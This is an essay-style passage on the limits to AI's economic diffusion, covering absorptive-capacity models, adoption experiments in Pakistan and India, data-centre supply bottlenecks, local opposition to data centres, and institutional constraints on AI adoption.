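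Comparisons between firms could give an answer sooner. The large returns to computers appeared over five to seven years, so early adopters of generative AI, including those that went out of business, should on average be ahead of similar firms by about the end of the decade. If they are not, the money probably went into systems that didn't work or reorganisations that didn't help.

Defenders of the theory could reply that AI keeps changing, so firms have to keep reorganising and the payoff is repeatedly delayed. This could be true for a while, but each year of delay would require more unmeasured investment, which would be increasingly hard to overlook.

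## Skills and prior knowledge as limits on catching up

A firm that wants to reorganise around a new technology has to know what to change, and that knowledge is harder to buy than machines. Economists disagree about what happens when the technology improves very quickly. In one standard model, users with few skills stay some distance behind the best methods but improve at the same rate. In another, they never reach that rate if the technology improves fast enough.

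### Research as a way of learning

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that doing research makes a firm better at using what others discover. Economists had previously treated research mainly as a way of producing new knowledge, which competitors could then copy cheaply. On Cohen and Levinthal's account, a chemical company needs its own staff working on catalysts to see what a rival's catalyst patent is worth.

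Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, based this argument on the psychology of learning. People remember and use new ideas more easily when they can connect them to what they already know. In one experiment, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP.

A firm's absorptive capacity depends on how well its employees understand one another, as well as on what each of them knows. A specialist who follows the research is of little use if colleagues cannot understand the specialist's explanations. The benefit of hiring is also limited, because newcomers need time to learn the firm's products, routines and unwritten rules. Even if the insurer that could not recognise an AI expert managed to hire one, the expert would start out knowing nothing about its claims.

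Absorptive capacity is cumulative for two reasons. What a firm learns this year makes learning easier next year, and it helps the firm judge which early developments are promising. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses both advantages. It may miss the signs that it should return, and returning becomes more expensive the longer it waits. In the extreme case, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout", staying out can be the sensible choice even if investing early would have been profitable.

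Lockout is hard to observe, so Cohen and Levinthal tested a related prediction. If firms do research partly to learn, they should do more of it where outside knowledge is useful but hard to absorb. Cohen and Levinthal combined data on the research spending of 1,719 business units in American manufacturing with a survey of research managers about which sciences mattered to their industry. They assumed that basic science is harder to absorb than applied science because it is less tailored to a firm's needs.

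As predicted, firms spent more of their revenue on research where basic science was more relevant, but not where applied science was. The exception was computer science, which was classed as an applied field but had an effect similar to that of some basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggest this is because the field advances quickly, since their theory also implies that firms need more research to keep up with fast-changing knowledge. The results show that firms spend as if they were trying to learn, but do not show whether they succeed.

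### Industries behind the leader

Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen (2004), in *Mapping the two faces of R&D*, looked for the learning itself. They compared productivity growth in the same industries across twelve OECD countries. In simplified form, their test is:

Productivity growth = a·R + b·R·G + d·H·G + other influences

R is an industry's research spending relative to its output, H is the education of the workforce, and G is the industry's productivity gap with the leading country. The first term captures invention, and the second captures learning. If b is positive, the same research adds more to growth in an industry that is further behind, because that industry has more to copy.

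The study found that research was important for both invention and catching up, and that education also played a major role. Estimates of the value of research that use data only from a country at the frontier mostly miss the learning effect, because that country has little to copy. Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, cite the study as evidence that ignoring absorptive capacity makes the social return to research look much too low.

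Not all studies find the learning effect. *Frontier Technology, Absorptive Capacity and Distance* (Kneller, 2002), which covered nine manufacturing industries in twelve OECD countries, concluded that research raised productivity but did not help industries absorb foreign technology. Such results are sensitive to method, partly because recessions and new inventions affect many countries at once and can look like learning. The evidence for education is more consistent. The same paper found that productivity depended on education, and *Absorptive Capacity and Frontier Technology* (Kneller and Stevens, 2003) found that industries used the best available technology more efficiently in countries with a better-educated workforce.

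### Closing a share of the gap

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, suggested why education might matter in this way. Better-educated American farmers tended to adopt profitable innovations earlier. Nelson and Phelps thought these farmers were better at telling good ideas from bad ones in farm journals and government advice. A farmer who can't do this is wise to wait until a neighbour has succeeded. They acknowledged that coming from a prosperous, progressive family may also explain both the schooling and the early adoption.

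They turned the idea into an equation:

Yearly improvement in practice = c·(T − A)

A is the level of technology people actually use. T is the frontier, the level they would use if new methods spread instantly. Each year people close a share c of the gap between A and T, and c depends on their education.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of practice, c·(T/A − 1). If the frontier grows at a steady rate g, practice eventually grows at the same rate. Setting the two rates equal gives the long-run gap:

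T/A = 1 + g/c

Suppose people close 5% of the gap between practice and the frontier each year. If the frontier grows by 2% a year, it settles at 1.4 times the level of practice, which puts it 17 years ahead. If it grows by 20% a year, it settles at 5 times the level of practice, but is only 8 years ahead. In both cases, practice eventually grows as fast as the frontier, because a wider relative gap means that closing 5% of it adds proportionally more to what people already have. In this model, a shortage of skills makes people poorer than they could be, but it doesn't permanently slow their growth.

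The adjustment takes time, however. If the frontier's growth suddenly rose from 2% to 20% a year, practice would still grow at 2% a year at first. Its growth would reach about 9% after five years and 16% after ten.

Nelson and Phelps also considered a simpler model, in which education sets a fixed delay in years. With a delay of 17 years, practice would not respond to the acceleration until year 17, and the frontier would end up about 30 times ahead of practice. They found this unsatisfactory because people should adopt new methods sooner when the methods are more profitable.

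In both models, education as a way of adapting to change pays off more when technology improves faster, and not at all when technology stands still. Education also has uses that don't depend on new inventions, such as training surgeons.

### A cap on catching up

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared this model with a logistic one. If we leave out a country's own inventions, the logistic version is:

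Growth rate of practice = c·(1 − A/T)

The part in brackets can never exceed 1, so practice can never grow faster than c, however far ahead the frontier is. The reasoning behind this limit is that distant technologies are difficult to use. A hospital with paper records needs digital records, then staff who trust them, before it can become fully automated. Each step depends on the one before, so adopting 5% of a fully automated hospital's software wouldn't take it 5% of the way there.

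With c at 5%, the models differ little when the frontier moves slowly and completely when it moves fast.

| Frontier growth per year | Frontier relative to practice, Nelson and Phelps | Frontier relative to practice, logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 4% | 1.8 times | 5 times |
| 6% | 2.2 times | Grows without limit |
| 20% | 5 times | Grows without limit |

Suppose again that the frontier's growth accelerates from 2% to 20% a year. With continuous compounding, the frontier reaches 7.4 times its old level after ten years. Practice reaches 2.5 times its old level in the Nelson and Phelps model, but only 1.4 times in the logistic one. In the long run, practice in the logistic model grows by almost 5% a year, so it takes about four years to make as much progress as the frontier makes in one.

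The two models therefore differ on whether absorption can limit the effect of very fast technical progress. In the first, absorption delays the acceleration by some years, while in the second it keeps most of the acceleration from ever reaching users unless their skills improve.

### What the record of 84 countries shows

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the models on the productivity growth of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, with the United States as the frontier. They estimated a general formula whose exponent equals −1 in the Nelson and Phelps model and 1 in the logistic model. Their main estimates of the exponent were 2.3 and 3.2. Neither differs significantly from 1, and both are above zero at the 10% significance level, which is fairly weak support for the logistic model.

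The logistic model also implies that countries below some level of education will keep falling behind. Benhabib and Spiegel put the threshold in 1960 at an average of 1.78 years of schooling among people over 25. Of the 27 countries below it, 22 fell further behind the United States over the next 35 years. But they estimated the threshold from the same growth figures, so this is not independent evidence for the model, and they say it is not a formal test. Support for the model also weakens when they use average schooling over the whole period, or adjust for factors such as climate, access to the sea and openness to trade.

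By 1995, only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were below the threshold. Both models predict that every other country in the sample would eventually grow as fast as the United States, so most of the data don't help distinguish between them. The models differ most when the frontier moves very fast, but no country has had to follow a frontier growing by 20% a year.

In the logistic model, the threshold of two years of schooling would rise in proportion to the frontier's growth rate, other things equal. If the frontier moved ten times as fast, the 1960 threshold would be almost 18 years, more than the average adult has in any country. This number should not be taken literally, because it extends a weak estimate far beyond the data. But it does show that the claim that most countries have enough education to keep up depends on the frontier moving slowly.

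Past technologies give some support to each model. New inventions have reached poorer countries increasingly quickly, as Nelson and Phelps would predict for a faster frontier. But for most of two centuries those countries fell further behind in how intensively they used new technologies, which looks more like the logistic model. Perhaps the Nelson-Phelps model describes products that work on arrival, such as phones, and the logistic model describes technologies that need a long series of local changes.

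Skilled people can also move away from the places that need them. Aghion and Jaravel discuss research on American states that found spending on research education raised growth most in states already near the productivity frontier, while two-year colleges did more for states further behind. Migration of skilled workers to the more advanced states accounted for nearly 40% of the total effect. A lagging region that trains AI specialists may similarly lose them to more advanced regions.

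### A better way to cut a football

*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2015) examines what happens inside firms that ignore a good technology, which cross-country data can't show. It studies a cluster of manufacturers in Sialkot, Pakistan, that makes about 30 million footballs a year. Workers use a metal die to cut the 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons of a traditional ball from sheets of artificial leather. The researchers had a new die that cut more pentagons from each sheet.

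The new die lowered total costs by about 1%. The firms' average profit margin was 8%, so the saving would have raised profits by more than a tenth. According to *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre for randomised trials, researchers randomly divided 132 firms into three groups. One received the die, a blueprint and a 30-minute demonstration, another received the die's cash value, and the third received nothing. After 15 months, only five or six firms had used the die to make at least 1,000 balls.

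The workers had good reason to dislike the new die. Most firms paid cutters by the piece, and cutting with the die was slower, at least until they had practised, so cutters would lose wages while the owner saved on material. The NBER's *Organizational Barriers to Adoption of New Technology* (2015) reports anecdotal evidence that some workers misled their employers about the die's benefits.

The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. At 15 of these firms, they offered one cutter and one printer a bonus of about a month's wages for showing the owner that they could use the die. The other 16 got only a reminder and the offer of another demonstration. Among firms that had not already adopted the die, 5 of 13 in the bonus group adopted it within six months, compared with none of 13 in the other group.

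These are small numbers, but the difference is unlikely to be luck. If exactly five of the 26 firms would have adopted the die anyway, the chance that all five were in the bonus group would be only about 2%. The bonus of $120 to $150 per worker was too small to cover much of the cost of switching, so it probably worked by giving the workers a reason to tell the owner the truth.

The obstacle here was the owners' dependence on their cutters to judge the die, rather than a lack of skill in the ordinary sense. The cutters understood the die well enough, and J-PAL reports that neither the ability of managers and employees nor firm size explained which firms adopted it. An insurer that asks its claims staff whether an AI agent can do their work has the same problem, and its staff have more to lose than the cutters, who faced a few weeks of slower work.

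According to follow-up surveys, some owners didn't change how they paid their workers because they worried about disturbing existing arrangements with them, and some because they knew little about other ways to pay them. The second reason is a lack of knowledge about management rather than football manufacturing.

### Management in Indian weaving mills

Another experiment tested what happens when outsiders supply management knowledge. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial and its long-term results. The trial covered 28 plants at 17 textile firms near Mumbai, which averaged about 270 employees and $7.5 million in annual sales.

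The consultants looked at 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as recording why looms break down and reviewing quality every day. Before the trial, 93% of the treatment plants recorded defects in their cloth, but only 29% monitored the records daily, and none had a standard system for acting on them. Offices that try to introduce AI often also have data they don't use.

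All the plants in the trial received a one-month diagnosis with recommendations, and the treatment plants also received four months of help in carrying them out. The share of the 38 practices in use rose by 38 percentage points in the treatment plants and by 12 points in the control plants. More than 100 other plants in the area, which received nothing, did not change on average. Advice alone therefore seems to have helped, but much less than advice combined with help in carrying it out.

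Total factor productivity rose by 16.6% in the treated firms relative to the control firms, and the researchers estimate that profits roughly doubled. *Does Management Matter?*, the original report on the experiment, concludes that the firms had not adopted the practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Some firms had not heard of the practices, and many directors doubted that the practices would help. The directors agreed to the more complex changes only after simple ones had produced results in part of the factory.

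When the researchers returned in 2017, the treatment plants had lost about 40% of their original improvement in management, and the control plants had lost about two thirds of their smaller improvement. Plants tended to drop a practice when the plant manager left, the directors were busy, or few other firms used it. Output per worker was still about 35% higher in the treated firms than in the control firms, although the researchers had to estimate it from basic data such as the number of looms.

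The new practices spread to other plants in the same firm, but hardly at all to other firms in the study. Five plants that belonged to treated firms but received no consulting raised their use of the practices by 17.5 percentage points within about two years. Their owners could copy what they had seen working in the plants that did receive consulting.

The experiment gives some reason for optimism about the share c. These firms had been operating for 20 years on average, and a few months of help closed a good part of their gap to standard practice. A shortage of skills that has lasted for decades can therefore take much less time to fix. But the help came from a leading international consultancy, which could not have sent a team to every mill in India. An AI system that did this work well would not have the same limit.

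### What skill the use of AI requires

Using AI well takes at least three skills: choosing a suitable task, judging the output, and changing the surrounding work. The same person doesn't always have all three. Typing a question into a chatbot takes almost no skill, so adoption figures are a poor measure of any of them.

When the firm takes care of the first and third, unskilled workers can gain the most. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best agents gained little speed and their quality fell slightly. The assistant had learned from past conversations, so it gave beginners some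 of their best colleagues' knowledge.

By contrast, an AI adviser widened the gap between stronger and weaker businesses in a trial in Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2024) gave an adviser based on GPT-4 to some of 640 small-business owners, chosen at random. On average, it had no effect on their results. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by about 15 to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, while those whose businesses were doing badly did 8 to 10% worse.

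The two results are compatible. A support agent deals with a narrow range of problems and soon finds out whether the customer is satisfied. The shopkeepers had to decide what to ask, which advice suited their business and how to act on it, and they might not learn for months whether they had chosen well. Both experiments used models that are now very old. A current model would give better advice, but it would still have only the information about the shop that the shopkeeper thought to provide.

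Differences in AI use between countries fit the idea that skills matter but do not prove it. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 found that countries with 1% higher income per person used Claude about 0.7% more per head. Besides more skilled workers, richer countries have better internet connections, more office jobs and more people who can afford a subscription. WIPO lists skills shortages alongside infrastructure gaps, cost and regulation as reasons some regions fall behind in digital technology, and does not separate their effects.

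Anthropic's January 2026 report estimated how many years of education a person would need to understand users' prompts and Claude's answers, and found that the two estimates were almost perfectly correlated across countries. People who ask more sophisticated questions get more sophisticated answers. This may just mean that Claude adapts to its users, but it also means that access to the same model does not give everyone the same help.

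### Whether a system that explains itself lowers the requirement

In Cohen and Levinthal's theory, a firm's own research adds nothing to its absorptive capacity if using outside knowledge takes no special expertise. They expected learning to be easier when the knowledge is explicit and fits the firm's needs. An AI system can explain a method in the user's language, apply it to the user's records and answer follow-up questions, so many things should be much easier to absorb from it than from a journal article.

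There is some evidence that people learn from such systems. In the customer-support study, when technical faults interrupted the assistant, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before it was introduced, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions.

But people can also use AI to avoid learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students who practised without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without it. A second version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm, but its users did no better on the exam than students who had practised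 without AI. If absorptive capacity is cumulative, a firm whose junior staff get all their answers from a chatbot may have fewer people in ten years who can tell when the chatbot is wrong.

Explanations also help less with judging a technology than with operating it. The owners in Sialkot had already heard conflicting explanations of the new die from the researchers and their own cutters. They needed a reliable way to find out which was right, and a demonstration by a worker with nothing to lose provided one. Similarly, a computer can check a proof written in Lean, so a mathematician does not have to trust the AI that wrote it. But an AI agent's explanation of why it refused an insurance claim may be wrong even if it is clear and polite.

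Better explanations could still make a large difference to catching up. If they raised c from 5% to 20% in the Nelson and Phelps model, a frontier growing by 20% a year would be 3.5 years ahead of practice instead of 8. In the logistic model, the gap would keep growing even with c at 20%, though much more slowly. The gain would be greatest in work where users can check results easily, such as software with good tests. The insurer would still need somebody who understands claims to decide a sample of them independently and compare the answers.

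## Power, data centres and machines

A firm with skilled staff still needs machines, buildings and electricity, and it cannot always get them quickly, even if it has the money. Economists distinguish two reasons. One is time to build, the delay between ordering something like a power station and being able to use it. The other is adjustment costs, which rise when, for example, inexperienced crews work overtime to install equipment before the planning is finished.

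### What haste costs

The standard formula for adjustment costs is quadratic:

C = (φ/2) · (I/K)² · K

K is the capital stock at the start of the year, I is investment beyond what replaces worn-out equipment, and φ determines how much it costs to invest quickly. Because the formula squares I/K, investing twice as fast quadruples that cost for the year.

Suppose a company has $100 million of equipment and wants $200 million, and φ is 2. If it expands in one year, it pays $100 million for the equipment and another $100 million in adjustment costs. If it adds $20 million a year for five years, the adjustment costs start at $4 million a year, fall as the stock grows, and total about $15 million.

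Economists know φ only very roughly. Fumio Hayashi's 1982 estimates from American business data imply a value above 20, while Russell Cooper and John Haltiwanger's 2006 study of individual factories found one below 0.5. The one-year expansion costs an extra $25 million if φ is 0.5, which a company in a race might gladly pay, but an extra $1 billion if φ is 20. Some growth models designed for AI, such as GATE, include adjustment costs, so their results depend partly on φ.

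The formula also implies that a rich enough buyer can double anything in a year, which may be true of one company because it can outbid others for a place in the queue for transformers. If every company does this, the price rises but the queue stays just as long until someone builds another transformer factory.

### From chips to the grid

A data centre takes two or three years to build in most countries, but much of what goes into it now takes longer than that to get.

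The supply chain starts with processors. According to Supply Chain Connect's *The 2026 Supply Chain Supercycle*, every major AI processor shipping in 2026 came from a single manufacturing process, N3, at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Manufacturers then join the processors to stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a step called advanced packaging. This memory takes about three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory, so making more of it means making much less ordinary memory.

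The finished servers need transformers, which change the voltage of their electricity, and switchgear, which isolates faults. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* traces the transformer shortage partly to a special steel and a lack of skilled assembly workers. The site also needs a grid connection or its own power station, often a gas turbine. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), the manufacturer's regional head, Javier Cavada, blames turbine delays on supply chain capacity, not a lack of orders or capital.

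| Input | Supply in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| N3 processors | Demand expected to exceed capacity in the second half of 2026; smaller buyers short through 2027 | Supply Chain Connect |
| High-bandwidth memory | All 2026 output allocated before the year began | Supply Chain Connect |
| Transformers | About 128 weeks on average in the United States; three to five years for the largest | The Next Web |
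| Switchgear | Some suppliers full through 2028 | The Next Web |
| Gas turbines | Five years or more; Mitsubishi signing contracts for 2031 to 2034 | S&P Global |
| Grid connection | Over four years in several major markets | The Next Web |

Buyers who wait five years for a turbine spend most of that time in the queue. GE Vernova, the American manufacturer, had a backlog of 100 gigawatts in early 2026, or five years of work at its planned output of about 20 gigawatts a year. Doubling that output would halve the wait.

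Manufacturers are expanding, but cautiously. Hitachi Energy's new transformer plant in Virginia will not open until 2028. Some of the backlog may be double-counted, because buyers reserve places with several suppliers at once. Worldwide turbine orders rose from 58 gigawatts in 2024 to 100 in 2025, according to Utility Dive's *5 year waits and rising costs*, but turbine makers remember expanding for an American boom around 2000 that soon collapsed. Building a factory is risky because it takes three years to build and lasts thirty, while the shortage might last only five.

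### The narrowest point

*AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) identifies power grids, not AI chips, as the real bottleneck. This is probably right for new sites. In 2025, the International Energy Agency estimated that building a transmission line in rich countries takes four to eight years. Offering builders more money does little to speed up permitting. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power.

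Memory may limit the world's total supply of computing as much as electricity does. Memory makers sold out in advance at higher prices, whereas chips would pile up and get cheaper if electricity were the only limit. In its April 2026 report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

Developers can avoid the grid by generating their own electricity, and many in the United States plan to do so with gas. This mostly replaces the wait for a grid connection with a wait for turbines. The IEA estimates that these developers need to install 30 to 70% more capacity than they use, so that a data centre can keep running when a turbine stops. It found from satellite data that only about a fifth of these projects had started clearing land or building.

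Some of the wait for a grid connection comes from rules rather than a shortage of equipment. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including power plants, batteries and data centres, are stuck in connection queues worldwide. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that better use of existing lines and more flexible connection rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect in the near term. For example, a data centre that agreed to use less power at peak hours might connect years earlier.

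### How much electricity by 2030

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). They used about 485 in 2025, so the projection implies growth of nearly 16% a year. It comes from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, 2026, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*), so it shows where current policies lead and does not predict what governments will do.

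In April the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. That projection had hardly changed since 2025, even though the five largest technology investors were on course to raise their capital spending by about 75% in a year, to roughly $700 billion. According to the IEA, this was because shortages made the faster scenarios less likely.

The growth is also concentrated. Morales reports 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. If companies finished all the sites by 2030 and ran them at 80% of capacity, the sites would use about 350 terawatt-hours a year, or two thirds of the projected increase. Delays at a few dozen sites could therefore noticeably change the world total.

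Electricity supply is a poor measure of how much work AI can do. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Another year like that would add more capacity for simple tasks than five years of construction. But people keep moving to harder tasks, and an AI agent can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a chatbot answering a simple question. A power shortage therefore slows the spread of the most demanding uses much more than that of simple ones, such as drafting letters.

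### Forty towns say no

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77% of voters sided against the data centres and that citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures. Some measures ban construction and others halt planned projects. Organisers heard most about electricity bills, and opponents also object to air pollution and water use.

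These votes do not measure national opinion well, because a town is more likely to hold one if its residents are already angry. Forty places are also very few in a country with more than 30,000 municipalities and townships. But few municipalities or townships have spare power, and a developer who loses a site with a grid connection may have to join the back of another queue for one.

State governments could have a larger effect. Ruddock (2026) notes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Texas, where companies plan some of the biggest sites, elected a governor who had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. The state's new senator wants to end a sales-tax exemption for data centres that costs Texas a projected $3.3 billion. Losing the exemption would make data centres more expensive, while a moratorium would directly delay their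 construction.

### Work that needs bodies

Data centres supply cognitive labour, but much of the economy's work is physical. Suppose a substation takes four years: one for design and permits, two waiting for a transformer and one for construction. An AI system that did the design and paperwork instantly would save at most a year. It could save more time by finding a transformer sooner, or a design that needs a smaller one, but it could not do physical work such as digging the trench and pulling the cable.

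Robots could eventually do these things, but there are few of them. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, roughly one for every 770 workers in the world. Factories installed 542,000 that year, and the total stock grew by 9%, a rate that would double it in eight years. Most of them are fixed arms in car and electronics plants, where they repeat a few movements. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped only about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

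### The industrial explosion

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has made the main case that physical capital will not hold AI back for long. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, who might wear a headset and follow instructions step by step, and physical output rises perhaps tenfold within a few years. Robots then take over the manual work, and robot factories produce enough to copy themselves about once a year. Much later, nanotechnology could shorten the copying time to months or less.

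The first step addresses a real shortage. If transformer factories lack skilled assemblers, a system that helps beginners do skilled work would raise output before anyone built a robot. Inexperienced customer-support staff gained most from an AI assistant, and the same could be true of inexperienced electricians. But a tenfold rise in output would need about ten times as much steel and copper, unless workers wasted far less of both, and mines and mills take years to expand.

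AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses American input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, to trace how much steel, power and machinery the economy uses up in making more of the same. It estimates that if labour were nearly free, physical output would double roughly every year, compared with every few decades today. In *How fast is post AGI growth*, a Forethought podcast episode on the same method, the guest argues that this holds even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation, and that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier.

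A simpler calculation shows where such a number could come from. Today's capital produces about 0.4 times its value a year. If people reinvested all of that output, the capital stock would grow by 35% a year after wear and double in 2.3 years. If robots also ran every machine for three shifts instead of one, both output and wear might triple, and capital would then grow by 105% a year, so annual doubling is not absurd. But chip factories, refineries and many power stations already run day and night, so free labour would add little to the output of the equipment that is scarce now.

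Time to build slows the process further, because work on the machines that start running today began years earlier, in a smaller economy. Capital that would double in one year with instant construction takes two years to double if everything takes two years to build, and about three if everything takes five. Today's lead times would therefore slow an industrial explosion considerably but not prevent it.

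Very fast growth would also make old equipment and buildings almost irrelevant. If the capital stock doubled every year, 97% of it would be less than five years old, so existing warehouses with aisles designed for people would soon be a tiny part of the total. The podcast's guest expects such an economy to prefer cheap, disposable infrastructure, which would also be quicker to build.

### Aircraft, solar panels and AI factories

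Physical production has previously doubled within a year. The table compares three fast expansions with the larger systems around them. The first four rows use official American and Chinese statistics, and the last two use the IEA's figures.

| Case | Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| American military aircraft built per year, 1940–1944 | 6,000 to 96,000 | 1 year |
| American output as a whole, 1940–1944 | Up 77% | 4.9 years |
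| China's solar capacity, 2020–2024 | 253 to 887 gigawatts | 2.2 years |
| China's total power capacity, 2020–2024 | 2,200 to 3,350 gigawatts | 6.6 years |
| Capacity of data centres designed for AI, 18 months to early 2026 | More than tripled | Under 1 year |
| Electricity used by all data centres, 2025–2030 (projected) | 485 to 1,000 terawatt-hours | 4.8 years |

In each pair, the favoured part grew several times as fast as the whole. American aircraft makers could double their output every year because they took workers, metal and machine tools from the rest of the economy. Car companies stopped making civilian cars in February 1942 and converted their plants. The economy also had slack, with almost 15% of the labour force unemployed in 1940, yet it still took nearly five years to double.

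Wartime production also involved adjustment costs. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941, completed only a few dozen aircraft there by the end of 1942, and did not approach its target of one an hour until 1944. The economic historian Alexander Field estimates that productivity in American manufacturing fell during the war, as firms struggled with unfamiliar products and shortages of materials. Shipyards, however, learned quickly. They cut the time to build a Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, from about eight months to about six weeks, although Peter Thompson's 2001 study found that extra capital and lower quality explain part of the apparent productivity gain.

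China's record matters because its investment boom lasted longer and added durable capacity. China has invested more than 40% of its output for about two decades, roughly twice the American share, and its factories can make solar panels far faster than anyone expected in 2020. Its total power capacity still takes more than six years to double, partly because China does not need it to grow faster.

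Labour wasn't free in any of these cases, so they can't refute the argument about a fully automated economy. But they count against expecting a tenfold rise in all physical output within a few years while people still do the manual work. America in 1940 had idle workers, a government willing to pay almost anything and a product that manufacturers already knew how to make, yet total output less than doubled in four years.

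Robot production could grow the way aircraft production did, because the robot industry is small enough to draw steel, motors and engineers from other industries. If factories doubled their output of robots every year from its 2024 level, they would make another hundred million in about seven years. Working around the clock, those robots could work as many hours as about 400 million people. Making a billion robots would take about ten years, or about eighteen if output doubled every two years. These periods count from when the doubling starts, which will not happen until robots can do enough different jobs to be worth buying in such numbers.

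Towns may not want robot factories any more than they want data centres. Forethought's guest argues that competition makes restraint hard to sustain, because places that accept fast growth soon outproduce those that refuse it. This is plausible for countries, because greater output also gives them military power. Competition would be slower to sway a town whose residents mainly notice their electricity bills.

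## Laws, liability and organisational rules

A developer can order equipment for a data centre from a factory, but it also needs permission from the town, which may refuse. The firms that use AI need permission too. A hospital may need a regulator's approval before software can read scans, and an insurer needs to know who pays when an AI agent wrongly refuses a claim.

### How fast institutions change

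In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that laws, liability and organisational rules determine how quickly AI affects the economy. They compare AI to electricity and expect its transformative effects to take decades, even if models keep improving quickly.

Their argument starts from the difference between capability and reliability. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But that process took more than two decades, because a company can't put unsafe self-driving cars on thousands of streets to find out what they do wrong.

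Safety-critical uses also need slow validation. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis prediction tool that had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is a good sign of sepsis but comes too late to be useful.

Validation is even slower when accidents are rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. A larger fleet would shorten the test, but better software would not.

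Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating criminal risk, and found that most still rely on regression and other decades-old methods. They give safety as a major reason, but complex models often predict how people's lives turn out barely better than simple ones do, so some of the organisations using the older methods may have had little to gain by switching.

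Finally, organisations learn by doing. Much of what a firm knows is unwritten, so developers and users have to discover what works in each sector, and sometimes in each firm. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* argues that each round of AI progress must therefore wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. This seems wrong for mathematics and much of programming, where computers can check the results, but it is plausible for insurance claims and nursing.

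In September 2025 the two restated their position in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a long causal chain connects a capability to its effect on society, and that many of the limits along it are outside the AI system, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. They call this claim almost tautological. They also say their view is "as much a prescription as a prediction", because they think many of these limits should stay.

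Electricity's decades-long delay in raising productivity and the finding about old statistical methods are descriptions of the past. The claim that AI will also take decades is a forecast, and the four-step causal chain doesn't support it alone, because those steps could take two years or forty. The estimate of decades comes from past technologies, whose delays were partly due to immature machines. The claim that better AI can't remove the external limits is also a forecast, and the AI Futures Project disputes it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

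In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) keep the main forecast but expect capabilities to continue improving quickly. They give no number of years there and say only that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than capabilities will.

The argument applies to organisations that need approval, not to criminals, who don't need it. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan noted that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Some of AI's harms could therefore arrive years before most of its benefits.

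### Five hurdles for an AI agent

Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, breaks the problem down for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. He lists five hurdles in rising order of difficulty:

1. The user has to explain the task to the agent.
2. The agent has to actually try to do it.
3. The plan has to work once other people and agents respond to it.
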